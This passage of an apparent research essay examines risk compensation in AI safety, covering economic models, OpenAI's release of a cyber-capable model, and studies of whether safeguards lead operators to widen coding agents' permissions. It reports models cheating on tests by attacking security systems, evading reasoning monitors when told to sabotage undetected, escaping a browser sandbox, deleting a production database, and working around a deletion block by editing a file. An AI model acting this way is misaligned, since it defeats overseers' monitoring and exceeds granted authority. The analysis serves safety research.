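Trammell uses the limit to explain why people seem to compensate more in some activities than in others. An airline that ignored safety could offer passengers little more than slightly cheaper tickets and a few minutes saved by skipping the safety video. Flying is therefore already close to its limit, and safety improvements mostly aren't offset by greater risk-taking. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win, so he gives up something valuable when he slows down for fear of a crash. This fits the rise in NASCAR accidents after head restraints were introduced.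 Ordinary driving lies between flying and racing.

Assuming a sharp limit exaggerates the change, because real developers would approach the limit gradually. Trammell expects some risk compensation at every level of safety, but only a little when something other than safety limits deployment.

### Mistaken beliefs about safety

So far the developer has known exactly how dangerous its AI is. Suppose instead that it always believes its AI is as safe as twice the safety work would have made it. With k = 1 and no limit, it chooses C = 2S − 1. At S = 2 it picks a capability of 3, and the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. When S doubles to 4, it picks 7, and the chance drops to 17%. Overconfidence by a constant factor makes survival much less likely at every level of safety work, but it doesn't change whether more safety work helps or harms.

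The result is different when a developer overrates what each addition to safety work achieves. If it thinks doubling safety work makes an AI four times as safe, it might choose C = S² − 1. This developer also starts at a capability of 3 and a 22% chance of survival when S is 2. But when S doubles to 4, it raises capability to 15, and the chance of survival falls to about 2%. A developer that underrates additional safety work compensates less than an accurate one would.

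A company could therefore be too optimistic about its models in general without compensating in the wrong direction, but overestimating a new safeguard is directly dangerous. This makes it valuable to test independently how much safety a safeguard adds, even if the tests don't improve the safeguard.

### Races and supply chains

Most AI developers have rivals. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology successfully. Each state learns more about the technology over time. In every round it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning and the highest chance of causing a disaster that harms both states. In the model, enmity is how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster.

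In one of their examples, losing is 30% as bad as a disaster and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster per attempt, both states always deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the trailing state can wait until it catches up. Above about 20%, the leader can wait too. A safety improvement that moved the risk from just above 17% to just below it would lead the trailing state to stop waiting and raise the chance that the race ends in disaster. Further improvements would lower that chance, because both states would already be deploying the most dangerous version they had.

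These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous outcome that neither would want to leave. Real rivals may end up with a more dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes more generally that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the benefit of making those technologies safer.

Greater enmity never reduces the risk of disaster in this model, but it makes safety work more likely to help. Bitter rivals take the most dangerous option anyway, so a safety improvement can't make them less careful. Trammell, by contrast, thinks that risk compensation is generally a bigger worry in races. Both can be right, because a race makes a little more capability very valuable. This strengthens compensation among developers who are still careful, but in a sufficiently desperate race, no developer is still careful.

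A competitor that has fallen behind can also be more dangerous than one that has caught up. If enmity is high and the weaker version of the technology works fairly well, the trailing state uses it before learning how to do so safely. Once it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk. In the online race experiment with paired volunteers, falling behind only weakly affected people's choices, so this prediction needs better evidence before anyone applies it to AI companies.

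Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes do more good by making a less powerful version of a technology safer, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. Trammell gives similar advice. Making a medium-sized model safer to deploy gives a developer little reason to release a much larger one.

Companies in the same supply chain can weaken each other's safety efforts even if they don't compete. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) studied a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue, which grows as the finished product gets safer.

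A numerical version of their simplest case shows how a rule can backfire. Revenue is twice the product's final safety level, the companies split that revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| Rules | Safety of the developer's model | Safety of the finished product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
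| Finished product must reach 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer's model must reach 0.55, finished product 1.10 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without rules, both companies invest in safety and the product reaches a safety level of 1.00. A legal minimum of 0.90 for the specialist makes the product less safe, even though the product already exceeds that level. The developer knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.90 by itself, so it spends nothing on safety and still keeps half the revenue. Setting minimums for both companies makes the product safer and raises each company's profit, because neither can leave its share of the safety work to the other.

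This is crowding out, because the developer cuts its own safety work without making the model more capable. Laufer and colleagues find that the effect occurs in a wide range of settings. However, their model treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. A hospital that adapts a chatbot can add filters and approval prompts, but it may be unable to replace refusal training that the developer left out. If the hospital can't meet the legal minimum alone, it will have to demand a safer model or abandon the product, and a developer that does nothing will lose revenue.

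### How much developers hold back

A critic of Trammell's model argued that it may not apply to AI, because developers were not holding back much. If a company is already going as fast as it can, better safeguards can't encourage it to go faster, so safety work simply makes things safer. The critic added that much technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risks are, which could make the most reckless developers more careful.

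Trammell largely accepted this for the AI systems of the time, which he considered neither very capable nor very dangerous. He expected it to change if developers became able to build systems with enormous benefits and serious risks. Developers would then have strong reasons both to release such systems and to wait, and a safety improvement could be enough to make them release.

OpenAI did restrict its own use of a model in the summer of 2026, after another of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the first model, Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale of cybersecurity risk. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

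The company also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security measures brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring the models used roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. The company's largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August and restarted ten days later.

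These are OpenAI's own accounts, and the delays lasted only weeks. The accounts still show that safety concerns were limiting what a leading developer did, which the critic thought wasn't happening. A developer that is waiting for better safeguards will do more when it gets them. Risk compensation is therefore possible in 2026, though this doesn't show that any safety gain was lost.

OpenAI showed the most restraint in what it let ordinary users do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the model had to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw. The model completed 2.4% of the tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI therefore withheld much of the model's ability in this area from most customers. Anthropic does something similar with Fable 5.1 and its less restricted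 version, Mythos 5.1.

### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that could contribute to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" level must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches "Critical" needs such safeguards during development as well.

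Before OpenAI decides whether to deploy a model, staff compile one report on what the model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends deploying the model, requesting more tests or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI notes that the two reports parallel those in Anthropic's equivalent framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

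For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached it.

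On 18 August, when OpenAI already thought Astra might be Critical, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting its framework. OpenAI had meanwhile halted some work on Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether those controls met the standard that the framework still lacked.

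OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) confirmed the Critical rating. In one expert-led test described in the system card, Astra worked for 29 hours without guidance and broke out of a web browser's sandbox. That version of the browser lacked some security features, so the testers asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

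OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work, trained the model to resist jailbreaks and stay within its instructions, and added a system that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task or end a conversation. OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

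The safeguards had improved. In tests without the additional classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Four outside organisations looked for jailbreaks that would defeat the full set of safeguards without making the model much less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

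Better safeguards on a more capable model do not necessarily mean less harm. The share of those cybersecurity jailbreaks that got past the model itself fell from 41% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra, a reduction of almost five times. If a successful attacker could do more than five times as much damage with Astra, the expected harm from the same number of attempts would still be higher. The comparison is rough because the attackers had designed their prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes Astra look better, and because the additional classifiers would stop some of the attempts. Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges, but that doesn't measure how much more damage an attacker could do with it, since one reliable attack on a popular browser could matter more than dozens of lesser ones.

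Monitoring may also have become weaker just as OpenAI began to rely on it more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over what its written reasoning reveals, and when testers told it to commit sabotage without being detected, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI points out that the model did so mostly when instructed to, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The monitoring also runs asynchronously, so some harmful actions could take effect before it intervenes.

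### Planned release and unplanned compensation

A conditional release policy and risk compensation can look the same from outside, because in both cases a developer improves a safeguard and then deploys a more dangerous model. OpenAI's framework is designed to produce this result. The company decides in advance which capabilities require which safeguards, and it deploys the model when it judges the safeguards sufficient.

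Extra capability can use up a safety gain even when the developer plans for it. A developer that released each new model as soon as the remaining risk fell to a fixed ceiling would use every improvement in safety to deploy more capability, so the risk would stay at the ceiling, as it does in Trammell's model when k is 0. But the developer would have chosen that level deliberately, and others could see it and argue that it was too high. With unplanned compensation, nobody chooses the final level of risk. A company might become confident because its new monitor works well, then give its agents longer tasks or accept weaker evidence in the next safety review, without asking how much of the monitor's benefit was left.

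Most of what OpenAI did with Astra fits a plan. It used the definition of Critical it had published in April 2025 and didn't loosen that definition when a model met it. It also slowed development and restricted the abilities that had caused the concern. The safeguards probably made the release possible, since OpenAI held the model back while strengthening them.

However, the framework asked for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk without defining how reliable they had to be. *Path to Astra* describes what the safeguards must do, such as preventing attackers from using the model against well-protected systems, but gives no failure rate that would have stopped the launch. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI therefore had to decide what was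 sufficient for a Critical model when it had one almost ready to sell. A company in that position could lower its standard without noticing, and outsiders would have no earlier number to compare the new standard with.

Competition could change the standard too. OpenAI's framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. If every developer followed this rule, two of them could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because the one with stronger safeguards would have to remain more protective. But a single developer without such a rule could lower the standard for all the others. This would not count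 as risk compensation, even if it led to the same release, because the others would be responding to a rival's weaker safeguards rather than to greater safety.

OpenAI intends to widen access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities as its safeguards become more precise. Before each expansion, it could publish how often the safeguards may fail and what result would make it wait. This would make it easier to distinguish a planned expansion from risk compensation. If OpenAI expanded access after missing its own target, outsiders would know that it had lowered its standard.

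## Whether safeguards lead operators to give agents broader permissions

Surveys, usage records and an experiment have begun to show how people decide what an AI agent may do without asking. They provide evidence on the first four premises of the argument that visible safeguards make agents no safer: operators notice the safeguard, believe it lowers the risk, benefit from giving the agent broader permissions, and are free to do so. All four seem to hold for many programmers, but none of these studies varied a safeguard's visibility or strength and then recorded which permissions people granted.

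### Whether operators have the means and the motive

Automatic review is easier for operators to overlook than a container they set up themselves. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the reviewer in Cursor, which mostly examines actions that the sandbox and the list of allowed commands don't cover. It blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without involving the user. Only about 7% of chats include an interruption, so a typical user might rarely see the reviewer step in.

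People who switch from approving every command would notice the lack of prompts much sooner. But Cursor now starts new users in this mode, and they may have nothing to compare it with. If they give the agent broad permissions, they may just be accepting the default.

Operators seem to believe that safeguards reduce the risk. Some of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that controlled environments or their employers' safeguards made them trust agents more, even though they could not see everything the agents did. A respondent to the follow-up survey wanted to confine agents to selected folders and tools to avoid having to pay constant attention, an explicit plan to replace one precaution with another. But confinement doesn't reassure everyone. One interviewee's agent, working in a confined environment, asked to delete the C drive, which normally holds the Windows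 operating system. The interviewee remained wary of deletions and preferred to carry out any necessary ones personally.

Broader permissions also save effort. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, as very or extremely demanding. Developers therefore have a reason to want safeguards that let them supervise less. According to Anthropic, research agents at Nuro run overnight in auto mode and return finished code for review by morning. With approval prompts, someone would have to stay up to answer them.

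*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems and found that 16 let users set boundaries on what the agent could reach. Users can widen those boundaries by clicking "always allow", but the systems have no principled way of narrowing them again. Permissions can therefore accumulate even if the operator never decides that the agent should have more freedom. Sometimes the employer decides instead, as when the health company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

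### What programmers say they do

The most direct statements linking safeguards to permissions come from Salerno and colleagues' survey of practitioners. In it, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in an isolated environment, and 55.1% said the same when safeguards constrained risky actions. Three of the 18 interviewees also said they paid less attention to requests in a controlled environment. They gave agents more autonomy inside the workspace but required further approval for anything outside it.

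These percentages show what share of people selected each statement from a list, but not how much more those people would allow. Someone who would let a sandboxed agent install one package counts the same as someone who would let it run any command. Nobody compared the answers with people's actual settings.

In the survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% said they would never grant root access, which gives full control of a computer. If they mean this, a safeguard would not lead them to grant such access. But an operator can still grant it by accident, for example with a rule that allows every Python command.

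Wu and colleagues' survey of developers found no sign of the link between safeguards and agent autonomy that would be expected if safeguards made developers bolder. Respondents reported which safeguards they used and rated how independently their agents worked on 11 activities, such as testing and planning. None of the 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard showed a significant relationship.

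This counts against a large effect but doesn't rule one out. Cautious developers probably use more safeguards and grant less autonomy, which could hide an increase in autonomy after they adopt a safeguard. Some precautions also limit autonomy directly. 63% of respondents required approval or a warning before risky actions, and an agent that must stop for approval is by definition less independent. Correcting for 110 comparisons also makes a weak relationship hard to detect.

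In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who gave agents more autonomy also more often approved actions without close review. Some of these relationships were weak, with correlations as low as 0.16, but the survey was large enough to detect them. People whose agents have the most freedom may therefore review approval prompts least closely. This could be because some people are generally more relaxed about agents. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities accounted for only 2.1%.

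Yet when Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for safeguards: clear limits on the agent, actions that people could observe, or mistakes that they could undo. Perhaps the developers' existing safeguards did not provide these things. The developers may also have been wrong about how they would behave, because people can easily name a reasonable condition for trusting an agent without knowing whether meeting it would change what they do.

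### Yan's experiment with three permission designs

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan recorded what people approved instead of asking what they would approve. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven of these, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven overreached, for example by buying an airport lounge pass nobody had asked for.

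Yan compared three ways of handling permissions:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people had automated review. A model let eight necessary actions run and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached.
- 35 people began by writing rules. For spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information, they chose whether the assistant could act automatically, had to ask, or could never act. Anything outside these categories ran automatically.

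Although the rule-writers could set limits in advance, they approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who approved every action by hand and 46.1% among those with automated review. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the assistant to ask, 16 forbade it to act, and only 10 let it act automatically. When Yan invited these participants to grant broad permissions in advance, they seldom did, but they then approved many individual actions that went beyond the task.

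The 66.8% is not directly comparable with the other two rates, because the rule-writers' own rules determined which requests they saw. Suppose an assistant asks ten people for permission to read their private messages and six approve, a rate of 60%. If two of the four who would refuse had already written a rule forbidding it, only eight people would see the request. Six would still approve, so the rate would rise to 75% although nobody had changed their mind.

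We can use Yan's figures to bound how much of the difference this could explain. The 35 rule-writers each faced seven overreaching actions, 245 cases in all. Their rules blocked 31 of these automatically and let 15 run, so 199 reached them as requests. They approved 133. If we count the 46 cases that never reached them as denials, the approval rate is still 133 out of 245, or 54%. This estimate is deliberately low, because anyone who let a category of actions run automatically would presumably have approved them. Counting the 15 automatic actions as approvals gives 60%.

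The same calculation works for each action:

| Overreaching action | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules, requests shown | Own rules, unprompted cases counted as denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100% | 88.6% |
| Add travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% | 54.3% |
| Delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 48.6% |
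| Read bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% | 42.9% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% | 42.9% |
| Buy a lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% | 54.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% | 48.6% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Even on this strict count, rule-writers had the highest approval rate for every action, but their lead almost disappeared for the airport call and the bank transactions. The adjustment matters most for private information, which ten of the 35 rule-writers had prohibited. Selection therefore explains part of the difference but probably not all of it.

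Chance could explain some of the rest. Yan's main comparisons have margins of error of ±11 or 12 percentage points. If similar margins apply to the strict count, the 14-point gap between rule-writers and people who approved everything by hand is just large enough to be statistically significant, but the 8-point gap from automated review is not.

Assignment was not fully random either. Yan randomly assigned an initial 94 participants to the three designs, then recruited 19 more people for the rule-writing group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the initial 94, rule-writers blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action and 19 points less than those with automated review. The later recruits therefore did not create the difference, but only 16 of the initial participants were rule-writers.

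Rule-writers may have approved more because they felt safer. Having set their own limits, they may have assumed that anything that reached them was acceptable. Yan did not ask how safe they felt, so the study cannot confirm this. Yan did ask about control, effort, understanding, uncertainty and willingness to use the system, and found no reliable differences between the groups. This does not support the idea, suggested by Brandimarte and colleagues' privacy experiments, that people took more risk because they felt more in control. However, everyone reported a high sense of control, which left little room for a difference.

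Participants may also have found specific requests more persuasive than general ones. Before the simulated day, Yan asked whether the assistant should ever take actions such as permanently deleting an old record without being told to. The rule-writers later approved 24 of the 56 requests they received of a kind they had said the assistant should never carry out. Looking through a user's private messages, for example, may sound alarming as a general policy but harmless when the assistant is trying to fill in travel details.

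Leaving out the rule-writers gives a more useful comparison for judging automatic review. Yan assigned everyone in the other two groups at random, and they all had to decide on all seven overreaching actions, so selection could not affect which requests they saw. If a background checker made people less careful, those with automated review should have approved more. They approved 46.1%, compared with 40.3% in the other group, but a difference of that size could easily have arisen by chance in groups this small.

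That result is not conclusive. Participants with automated review were told that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure of, so each request was also a mild warning, which could have offset a tendency to relax. A coding agent's checker often gives no such warning, because it blocks or allows an action without involving the operator. The participants were also supervising an imaginary day with no real money or messages at stake, and they could not choose a riskier task or let the agent work for longer.

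### What usage records show

Product usage data show that many operators widen agents' permissions over time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening. Some of the increase comes from the shift itself, because someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while someone who has turned on automatic approval has to interrupt it. An interruption may also come after a harmful action has run.

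The study did not compare sessions with and without a particular safeguard, so it cannot show that safeguards caused the increase in automatic approval. Automatic review is unlikely to be the reason, because the data ended in early 2026, before Anthropic published its March account of auto mode. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and some users had probably always wanted the agent to have more independence but took a while to change the setting.

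The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. Anthropic included only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and published its results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been willing to approve actions automatically from the start. To find out how experience changes behaviour, Anthropic would have to follow the same users from their first sessions.

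The longest stretches of unattended work also grew. Anthropic found that the length exceeded by only one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

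Sandboxing changes permissions more directly. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of an 84% drop in permission prompts with sandboxing. An operator who switches the sandbox on accepts broader permissions for the agent.

The sandbox is meant to have this effect, which would occur even if the operator felt no safer. An additional response would be to enlarge the area the agent can reach or give it riskier tasks. Wang and colleagues describe a July 2025 incident in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, and they trace it to a sandbox configuration that let the agent write to production systems during development work. The case shows that a sandbox can coexist with dangerous permissions, but not that anyone granted those permissions because the sandbox was there.

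With auto mode, the developer made the decision for many users. Anthropic made it the default in Claude Code on several paid plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. When a user accepts the default, Anthropic rather than the user has responded to the safeguard. Anthropic tested the checker, judged it at least as safe as the average user's approvals, and removed most of the prompts. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

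Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise adopters of auto mode had about 25% more pull requests. They may have trusted the checker and given their agents more work, but shorter waits or more productive teams could also explain the difference. The figure also doesn't measure whether the additional work was riskier or needed wider access.

### Trust, better models and real protection

Operators can have good reasons to widen permissions that are unrelated to safeguards. The simplest is that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent makes fewer mistakes, people have less reason to step in. The staff may also have learned to write clearer instructions, which would reduce the need for intervention even if the model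 and its safeguards stayed the same.

Evidence from other settings supports the idea that an agent's performance affects the permissions people give it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people what data an imaginary personal assistant could share. Fewer were willing to let an agent apply their permissions automatically when it made mistakes. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 31.8% of practitioners said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

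People also judge whether they could undo a mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send messages, for five everyday tasks. They were most wary when it drafted and sent an email to a professor. On five-point scales, they rated their trust in the agent for that task at 3.10 on average and their wish for it to ask before acting at 4.65. Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but did not produce the same reaction. *Assistant or Actor?* suggests that people withdraw trust mainly when other people will see an action and nobody can reverse it. Only the email task clearly had both features, so something else about writing to a professor might have mattered.

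If this explanation is right, operators who give agents broader permissions inside a sandbox may be responding to the real protection it provides, which would be a sensible form of risk compensation. Researchers could test this by comparing permissions for file edits and emails. A sandbox makes it easier to recover from a bad file edit but can't recall a sent email, so operators who understand this should loosen permissions for file edits but not for emails. If they loosen both, they are relying on the sandbox for protection it doesn't provide.

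Trust in the agent and better models can explain most of the growth in automatic approval that Anthropic recorded, even if operators weren't responding to safeguards. They explain less of what Salerno and colleagues' respondents said about isolated environments, because the respondents were describing where the agent worked, not how good it was. About as many respondents cited safeguards as cited trust in the tool or its vendor, but they could choose both, so the survey can't show which mattered more.

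### How to test the effect directly

A decisive experiment would separately vary whether operators are told about a safeguard and how well it works. Researchers could give several hundred programmers the same agent and the same tasks, with an automatic checker running in every session. A randomly chosen half would see a notice that a checker was reviewing the agent's actions, and the other half would not. Researchers would also independently randomize the checker's strength, so that it stopped 90% of harmful actions for some programmers and 30% for others. The four resulting groups would include people with a strong checker they didn't know about and people with a weak one they did.

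The researchers would record which folders, commands and network connections each person allowed before the agent started, and again after every task. They would also record how many tasks people handed over and how long they spent reading requests. The timing would help to separate reassurance from learning:

| What operators respond to | Permissions at the start | Permissions after several tasks |
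|---|---|---|
| The visible checker | Broader among people who see the notice | Still broader among people who see the notice |
| The agent's record | About the same in every group | Broader among people with the strong checker |

Both could happen. People might trust the notice at first, then lose that trust after the weak checker let something through. Asking them how safe they felt, before they chose the first permissions, would show whether the notice had changed their beliefs. Yan's study did not measure this.

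Every group would need to receive the same number of approval prompts. Otherwise, people with the visible checker might give the agent more work because they were interrupted less, not because they felt safer. Participants would also need something to lose, so the researchers could pay them for each completed task and deduct money for each damaged file. To prevent real harm, the researchers would have the agent work on copies of the files inside a second, stronger sandbox that participants did not know about.

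The groups would have to be much larger than Yan's. If 40% of programmers would give the agent broad access without the notice, and the notice raised this to 50%, researchers would need nearly 400 people who saw the notice and as many who did not to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Yan's groups had between 34 and 44 members, enough to detect large effects but not one of this size.

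A developer could run part of the experiment on its real product at little expense. Every user would keep the same checker, so nobody would be exposed to a weaker safeguard, and a randomly chosen half would see a reminder that it was running. This would show whether the reminder alone makes operators loosen their settings when their own files and jobs are at stake. It would not show how they respond when the checker's strength changes.

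Auto mode became the default for Team customers on 14 August 2026 but remained optional for Enterprise customers. Anthropic could also use this difference to check whether Team users then gave their agents longer tasks, wider file access or more network connections, compared with similar Enterprise users over the same weeks. The comparison could not separate the effect of feeling safer from that of seeing fewer prompts, so it could not replace the experiment. But because Team users did not choose when the default changed, it would avoid much of the selection bias in comparing people who adopted auto mode with people who didn't.

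## Whether broader permissions use up the safety gain

Many operators have the motive and the freedom to let an agent do more when they trust its safeguard. The extra exposure needed to cancel the protection depends mainly on how many dangerous actions got through before and how many get through now.

### The break-even point

The harm an operator should expect over any period is the product of four quantities:

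expected harm = exposure × rate of dangerous actions × miss rate × severity

Exposure here is the number of actions the agent attempts, and severity is the average loss from each dangerous action that gets through. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions a month, one in a thousand is dangerous, the safeguard misses half of those, and each miss costs $2,000. The expected harm is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $10,000 a month.

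If a new safeguard changes only the miss rate, expected harm returns to its old level when new exposure × new miss rate = old exposure × old miss rate. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

new exposure ÷ old exposure = old miss rate ÷ new miss rate

In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers missed 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands and auto mode missed 116 of the same commands, so the break-even point is 910 ÷ 116, or about 7.8. Sampling error alone gives a range of 6.6 to 9.3. An operator who used to approve commands as the testers did could switch to auto mode and let the agent attempt almost eight times as many actions before expected harm returned to its old level. An operator who previously had no checks could let the agent attempt about nine times as many.

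| Exposure compared with before | Dangerous commands that get through (910 before the switch) | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 116 | 0% |
| 1.25 times | 145 | 4% |
| 2 times | 232 | 15% |
| 4 times | 464 | 44% |
| 7.8 times | 910 | 100% |
| 12 times | 1,392 | 161% |

The average increase in exposure is probably well below the break-even point. Teams that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests, which would offset about 4% of the gain if each request took as many actions as before. Longer runs between interruptions don't necessarily mean more exposure. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default, but an agent that stops once in 90 minutes instead of every ten minutes may have done the same work.

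A heavy user could still pass the break-even point. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Suppose an engineer used to run one session for eight hours a day, and the agent spent 40% of that time waiting for approval, so it worked for 4.8 hours. Four eight-hour sessions that never wait, plus a seven-hour overnight run, come to 39 hours of work, 8.1 times as much.

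### Severity and unfamiliar work

Broader permissions can raise severity as well as exposure. If the average loss doubles, the break-even exposure falls from 7.8 times to 3.9. A few very costly mistakes can cancel the safety gain even if the agent does no extra work. Suppose a missed action used to cost $500 because the agent could reach only one project's files, and the operator now gives it access to a database whose loss would cost $50,000. The gain disappears if about 7% of missed actions destroy the database.

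The dangerous actions that a checker misses may be less harmful than average, which would help preserve the safety gain. When Yang and colleagues stated the limits of each task, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. Its explanations for nearly all of these approvals mentioned that the action was small, limited or reversible.

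New permissions can also take an agent into work where the checker is less reliable. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling old jobs on a shared computer cluster. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, compared with the 17% Anthropic had reported for real cases of overreach. It missed fewer of these actions in high-impact environments than in low-impact ones (75% against 88%), but wrongly blocked more permitted actions (35% against 9%).

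Part of the problem was that auto mode does not check edits inside the project folder, which made up 37% of the actions that changed anything. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it achieved the same effect by editing the file that listed them. Auto mode also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions that it did check.

An operator who extended auto mode from ordinary coding to work like this would raise both the miss rate and exposure. At a miss rate of 81%, the break-even point against someone who missed as much as the testers would be only 1.07. That comparison probably overstates auto mode's advantage, because operators know limits they have not written down and might catch more than the testers did. It also understates how well auto mode performs in everyday use, because most of the violations broke rules that nobody had stated, as Yang and colleagues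 found when they later reused these tasks. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and 17% to the different kinds of work, not to a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

### Failures that occur together

Multiplying the miss rates of combined safeguards gives the correct overall miss rate only if the safeguards fail independently. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, that this kind of calculation gives organisations a false sense of control.

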